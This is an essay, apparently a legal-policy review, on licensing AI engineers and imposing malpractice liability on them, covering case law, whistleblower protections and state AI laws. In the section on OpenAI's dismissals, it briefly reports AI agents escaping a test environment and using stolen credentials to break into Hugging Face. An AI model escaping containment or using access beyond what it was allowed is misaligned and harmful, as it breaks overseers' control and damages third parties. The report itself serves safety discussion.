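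If the employer pays the premiums and the insurer pays the damages, personal liability costs the engineer very little. Sharma presents this as an advantage, arguing that a company that bears the cost will avoid putting its engineers in risky situations. But the law can already make companies pay for their employees' negligence, and California, where many large AI companies are based, generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs.

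This weakens the case for targeting individuals. A patient who sues the engineer for malpractice may collect from the company's insurer, after meeting a harder standard than ordinary negligence. The patient might do better by suing the company directly. The engineer would still have to testify, her reputation might suffer, and a judgment against her could prompt the board to investigate. These consequences could make her more careful, but their deterrent effect depends much less on money than Sharma's account suggests.

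Insurers could also influence the work by charging more to companies that skip basic tests. But Sharma blames insurers for helping to lower standards in medicine and wants the federal government to stop them from doing the same to AI engineering.

### What courts have done with software malpractice

Over several decades, American courts have nearly always refused to create malpractice liability for software. Tobey, a doctor and lawyer, reviews the cases up to 2018. The main exception is *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), in which a federal appeals court held computer consultants to a professional standard after they helped a client buy a computer system. An Indiana court reached a similar result in 1986, reasoning that a customer who orders custom software is more like a patient seeking treatment than a shopper buying soap.

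Most other courts disagreed, pointing out that programmers had no uniform training, no binding standards of their own and no license. In *Superior Edge v. Monsanto* (2014), Monsanto argued that a software company had committed malpractice by failing to deliver a working product on time. The federal court rejected the claim, partly because Missouri generally limits professional negligence to licensed fields. It distinguished *Diversified Graphics* because the consultants in that case worked for an accounting firm. Tobey thinks the court misread the earlier case, which had judged the consultants on their knowledge of computers.

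Tobey predicts that courts will change their minds as AI takes over work that doctors and lawyers used to do. If a programmer is the only person responsible for a diagnosis, patients will expect the same accountability from the programmer that they used to expect from a doctor. Courts could also rely on a widely used summary of tort law, the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which applies a special standard of skill to trades such as plumbing as well as to professions.

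These cases support Sharma's claim that courts are unlikely to apply customary care to AI engineers without a license. They are weaker evidence of how courts would treat an injured patient, because the leading disputes were between businesses that had contracts with each other. When the only loss is financial, tort law generally limits such parties to contract claims, and a malpractice claim was one way around that rule. A patient with heart damage would not need a malpractice claim, since she could sue for ordinary negligence.

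The court in *Diversified Graphics* also observed that a breach of the professional standard is "more exacting and difficult to prove than breach of ordinary care", so a plaintiff might not want that standard to apply.

### Choi's alternative

Choi thinks Sharma's explanation of professional liability is wrong. In his view, courts should defer to an occupation's customs when three conditions hold:

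1. Practitioners must exercise considerable judgment because the science is uncertain.
2. Bad outcomes are unavoidable, even when the work is competent.
3. Society needs the service in spite of those outcomes.

A license is neither necessary nor sufficient for malpractice rules to apply. Choi points out that courts first applied these rules to doctors and lawyers when professional education and ethics were poorly developed. He also notes that courts have "deprofessionalized" architects and engineers by holding them to ordinary reasonable care. This is a problem for Sharma, who uses licensed engineers as a model.

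Sharma and Choi also disagree about whether customary care depends on public trust. Sharma says that AI engineers will benefit from the doctrine if they keep the public's trust, and that doctors temporarily lost its protection when they failed to. Choi replies that courts created the doctrine when medicine and law had little prestige, and that professionals most need protection from juries when the public distrusts them.

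Sharma's view is closer to what judges have said in software cases, but Choi better explains why the customary care standard exists. His point about architects and engineers also means that a license alone might not secure that standard. Congress could settle the question by specifying the standard of care in the licensing statute.

Choi prefers to start with strict liability for AI. He compares AI to early aviation, which was new and risky enough that airlines and aircraft makers had to pay for the harm from crashes even if they had been careful. In 1938, an influential summary of American tort law described aviation as too hard to control, too dangerous and not yet common or essential. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, Choi would have courts use customary care for decisions that require real professional judgment, and reasonable care wherever experts agree on a baseline.

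Choi doubts that the professional standard suits AI, partly because he expects AI work to be easier to standardize than conventional software. Sharma attributes his doubt to the field's newness and its lack of agreed standards. Newness does matter to Choi, but a lack of agreed standards doesn't explain his doubt, because in his theory disagreement among experts is a reason to adopt customary care.

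Choi gives technical reasons for this. A programmer writes many instructions, and an error in any one can cause a failure that testing the others would not reveal. An AI developer usually starts with existing software, chooses some settings and lets the training data shape the model. She can then measure its error rate on examples not used in training. Choi admits that such tests can mislead when the examples do not represent the real world, as in the triage case. But failing to test on local patients is the kind of mistake experts could agree to prohibit, and a jury could then judge it under ordinary reasonable care.

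Choi also doubts whether society needs AI. In 2024 he wrote that people were only beginning to use deep learning in everyday life and that losing it would not cause the acute hardship of losing doctors, lawyers or software. That premise is much weaker now that AI is common at work and at home. AI also increasingly produces software, which Choi regards as essential, so he would have difficulty treating AI as optional.

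However, not every AI product has become essential. A hospital can go back to its nurses after using a triage model for a month, but it might not be able to after reorganizing its emergency department around the model. Choi's theory would make more sense if courts applied it to particular uses of AI, with strict liability for new and dangerous ones.

The triage case also shows a drawback of strict liability. Suppose the model saves 50 patients whom nurses would have missed but misses 5 whom nurses would have caught. The company might have to compensate the 5 without credit for the 50, and it could withdraw a tool that was saving lives. Still, unlike malpractice liability, strict liability would give the company a reason to pay for useful precautions before they become customary.

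### Standing, Section 230 and suits against individuals

Sharma argues that malpractice claims can bypass the rules on standing and the Section 230 shield for online services. The argument about standing is mostly wrong, because a malpractice plaintiff in federal court still needs a concrete injury. State courts can be more lenient about who may sue, but malpractice itself requires harm that the law compensates, so a claim over a small loss of privacy or subtle manipulation would probably fail there too. Sharma partly concedes this by offering the disciplinary board as a fallback for people who cannot get redress in court.

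Calling a claim malpractice would not avoid Section 230 either, because courts look at whether the claim treats the defendant as the publisher of someone else's words. A claim about careless design has a better chance. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The triage patient could make a similar argument about the missing test, but she could also make it in an ordinary negligence or products liability case. A disciplinary board that punished the engineer for skipping the test would also be judging conduct rather than speech. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting malpractice claims from Section 230 in the statute that creates the license.

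Recent AI lawsuits have moved forward without malpractice claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The company had relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230, so the ruling did not settle how far Section 230 protects chatbots. She also sued the company's two founders personally, and the judge let her gather evidence on whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over them.

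Other plaintiffs have sued individuals. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025 after their son's suicide, sued Sam Altman as well as the company. The Texas attorney general has also sued both, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. That suit relies on consumer protection law.

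The individuals named in these suits are founders and a chief executive, who can decide what their companies release. Sharma's malpractice claim would instead be against the engineer who approved the system, and her seal rule would make that engineer responsible for the whole team's work. An executive who ordered the release but held no license might not be open to a malpractice claim.

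## Refusing an employer's orders, and getting the law passed

Malpractice liability would fall on the engineer who approved an unsafe product, even if an executive had ordered her to. Sharma thinks this risk would also strengthen the engineer's position. If she could lose the right to practice by obeying, she has a reason to refuse, and her employer must take it seriously.

### What Sharma thinks engineers would gain

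Sharma compares the engineer to a hospital doctor. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients in a day if the extra work would force her to commit malpractice. Similarly, an engineer could reject a deadline that left no time for safety checks. The engineer's employer would have a financial reason to listen, since it would probably pay for her malpractice insurance.

Sharma also wants engineers to share safety information outside their companies. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new techniques from colleagues for personal gain, and American law stops people who patent surgical procedures from enforcing the patents against other medical professionals. Airlines used to be secretive about safety incidents, but now exchange reports that lead to industry-wide warnings. Sharma would make AI companies share what they know about serious risks and promising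 precautions. If an engineer fell out with her employer over any of this, she could leave and keep her license.

The hospital comparison omits a protection that many doctors have. Many states restrict businesses from controlling doctors' medical decisions, under a rule called the corporate practice of medicine doctrine. Sharma's proposal has no equivalent for AI companies. A hospital also cannot treat patients without doctors, whereas an AI company may be able to get the same work from someone else.

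### Replacing the engineer who refuses

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, describe a developer who discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing this might make the tool perform worse. She tells her managers, who may ignore her or threaten to replace her. The researchers generalized the example from conversations with developers who had approached them at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs over ethical concerns.

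Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Society would do best if every developer refused unethical work, but refusing costs each developer so much that few will do it. Their remedy is a compulsory license, modeled on medicine, for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. An employer would then gain little by firing a developer who refused, because any replacement would have to follow the same code. (They published this more than two years before Sharma's first essay, which further weakens her description of professionalization as "wholly overlooked".)

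An example with invented numbers shows how the remedy would work. Suppose a manager orders an engineer to skip a safety test. If she refuses, the company either replaces her, in which case she loses 50 points, or gives in and runs the test. If she obeys, she loses 10 points to guilt. A compulsory license adds a 10% chance that she will lose her license for obeying, which would take away another 300 points, so her average loss from obeying rises from 10 points to 40.

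| Illustrative situation | Chance the company replaces her | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of obeying | Her cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No license | 90% | 45 | 10 | Obey |
| License, and every replacement must follow the same standards | 20% | 10 | 40 | Refuse |
| License, but the company can go outside the profession | 70% | 35 | 40 | Refuse |

If every replacement must follow the same standards, the engineer refuses and probably keeps her job, and the company probably runs the test. If the company can hire from outside the profession, she still refuses, but she probably loses her job and the company probably skips the test. The license then leaves her much worse off for a modest gain in safety. Her refusal also depends on enforcement. If the chance of losing her license fell below about 8%, she would again be better off obeying, and medical boards' record of discipline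 gives little reason to expect strict enforcement.

So the argument depends on how easily employers can avoid licensed engineers. Moving the work abroad is the easiest way to prevent. Congress could require a licensed engineer's seal on any AI product sold in the United States, wherever the company built it, and the engineer could refuse to sign until she had seen the foreign team's records. This requirement would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

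Unlicensed staff are a bigger problem. Strümke and colleagues admit that their plan fails if companies can claim that their employees are not AI developers, and Sharma's exemption for research makes that claim easier. A company could call the people who train its models researchers and show licensed engineers only the finished product. The engineers could still refuse to release it, but they would no longer control the early design decisions, which are Sharma's main reason for regulating engineers.

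AI agents, which can carry out long software tasks on their own, may weaken engineers' bargaining power the most. Agents have no license to lose, and a company using them would need far fewer engineers. Sharma's seal rule would still require a person to approve the product, but the company could find one compliant signatory more easily than a hundred compliant engineers. Doctors' refusals are powerful partly because hospitals need so many doctors.

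### Whether engineers or executives decide

Even an irreplaceable engineer does not choose what her company builds. In her Lawfare essay, Sharma considers the objection that AI development starts with the priorities of boards, executives and product teams. She replies that none of them has the expertise to judge whether a plan is feasible or wise. A hospital's board sets the budget and its administrators allocate the money, but neither can make a cut that would force doctors to commit malpractice.

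This reply applies better to hospitals than to AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were both researchers before they became chief executives. Even executives who understand the risks may decide to take them.

Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, gave the Senate some evidence of this in September 2024. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she said that at some companies the launch date determines how much safety work gets done. She gave an example at the hearing, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) for Tech Policy Press. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to review the safety of new releases, but Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. The board had no effective power to stop the release, so more expert advice would not have helped. Sharma's seal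 could supply that power, as long as the company could not simply find another engineer to sign.

Toner's testimony also supports Sharma's belief that engineers want help resisting their employers. She had heard people at several companies ask for "guardrails that we can point to that are external", though she did not say how many people. A law that regulated companies could also provide such guardrails. Toner recommended transparency requirements, stronger whistleblower protection and a federal authority that could license independent auditors. Licensing auditors would have one advantage over licensing engineers, because an auditor would not work for the company she was checking.

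### The dismissals at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over the kind of information sharing that Sharma wants to encourage. That July, the company had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August.

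On 9 October OpenAI publicly defended dismissing the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), carried by ABC News. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company gave no further details.

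Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

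It is unclear from these accounts who is right. Nolan (2026) observed in the Fortune article *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A licensing board could have written a standard on what engineers may tell outside evaluators and then heard evidence on whether these three had followed it.

But a board could also have made the researchers' position worse. Professional codes usually protect confidential information, so OpenAI could have filed a complaint against them. A researcher dismissed by one company can now work for a rival, but a licensed engineer who lost a disciplinary case could not legally build commercial AI for anyone. The three might not have needed licenses, however, under Sharma's exemption for research.

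### What a license would add to whistleblower law

A license does not by itself stop an employer from firing the person who holds it. Most American employers can fire staff for almost any reason, although courts make some exceptions for firings that violate public policy.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor cited the Hippocratic oath when she objected to testing on patients a drug that contained saccharin. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee, but ruled against her because the oath did not clearly forbid the research. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), a company fired its own lawyer after he tried to stop it from selling faulty kidney dialysis equipment. The Illinois Supreme Court would not let him sue for retaliation, partly because his professional duties already required him to report the danger. California's courts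 have been more generous to lawyers in his position, but these cases suggest that an oath to do no harm would give engineers little protection. Engineers would need precise standards and a statute that expressly prohibited retaliation.

California already forbids employers from punishing workers who refuse to break the law or who report suspected violations to the government. Toner was concerned that existing whistleblower laws do not cover some safety problems, and a dangerous design decision may be legal. Sharma's license would help, because a statute that made the profession's standards binding would make many unsafe orders illegal.

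In 2025 California tried to close part of this gap with SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The final law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

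These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues who have the power to investigate. The list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so SB 53 might not have protected Korbak even if his account is correct. A legislature could add approved evaluators to the list without licensing anybody.

### Whether engineers would support it

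Sharma acknowledges that AI engineers have libertarian leanings and distrust officials, but argues that they would be more willing to follow standards they helped write. The Association for Computing Machinery's opposition to licensing software engineers suggests that many would still object.

She expects lawsuits to change AI engineers' minds. She predicts that when public enthusiasm for AI fades, plaintiffs will sue engineers as they once sued doctors and accountants, and juries will be unsympathetic. Like American doctors in the mid-1800s, the engineers might then campaign for licenses, in their case to gain the protection of the customary-care standard.

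The comparison with doctors is imperfect because AI engineers have less to gain from licensing. Patients sued doctors personally, while people harmed by AI have mostly sued companies and their leaders. Companies therefore have more reason than engineers to seek protection, and they could lobby for limits on their own liability instead. Doctors also wanted to drive out untrained competitors who were damaging the profession's reputation, whereas AI engineers already earn very high salaries without a license. Engineers might change their minds if plaintiffs began to sue them personally, but it would take Sharma's proposal to make such suits common.

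### Whether licensing would slow innovation

Critics of licensing also worry that it would stop people from trying new ideas. In response, Sharma proposes separating discovery from commercialization by exempting research laboratories and open-source communities from licensing. She also expects the malpractice standard to leave commercial engineers room for unusual methods.

This distinction works for a university laboratory but poorly for the leading companies, where the same team may develop a new method and the product that uses it. Sharma writes that after ChatGPT appeared, "Research labs merged with product factories overnight". Licensing would probably slow these companies down, and she wants it to, at least when they are cutting corners. Excluding talented people who lack the required degree is harder to justify, but an exam open to self-taught engineers would exclude fewer of them.

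Opponents of AI regulation often argue that any delay would help China. Toner told the Senate this argument is weaker than it sounds, because China regulates its own AI industry and faces economic problems and limited access to advanced chips. She also cited surveys in which people were less likely to use a product described as containing AI, and argued that sensible rules could increase their trust. But she was defending "light touch" measures, and a compulsory license for every commercial AI engineer is much more demanding.

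### What legislators have done instead

Sharma's idea came up in Congress at the hearing where Toner testified. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, told Senator John Kennedy that lawyers and doctors lose their licenses for violating their profession's code, and that he saw no reason to treat technology differently. Kennedy asked whether the government would need an agency to enforce such a code. Harris replied that Sharma had been writing about "creating a malpractice regime for engineers who develop AI". Kennedy then asked why existing tort and contract law was inadequate, and Toner answered without discussing Sharma's proposal.

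The mention is weak evidence of political support. Harris had already advised Sharma on the proposal, and she thanks him in her article. He also endorsed the framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, which would license companies.

No legislature appears to have proposed a license for individual AI engineers since then. Lawmakers have concentrated on companies, as three prominent measures show.

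| Measure | Status | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers of the most powerful models must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
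| The federal AI LEAD Act | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Developers would be liable for defective design and inadequate warnings, as makers of other products are | Injured people and government lawyers could sue |

The two state laws apply only to models trained with enormous computing power, and Sharma criticizes this kind of threshold. Neither law would cover a small model that a hospital uses to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The AI LEAD Act would cover it and would let an injured patient sue the developer without proving that any particular engineer had breached professional custom.

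SB 53 gives some engineers a version of the protection Sharma wants. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework also breaks the law. If the framework promises a test and a manager orders an engineer to skip it, she can reply that the order is illegal, and California's general ban on retaliation should then protect her. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, so it could remove the test before giving the order. Under Sharma's proposal, the licensing board would decide whether the test could be removed.
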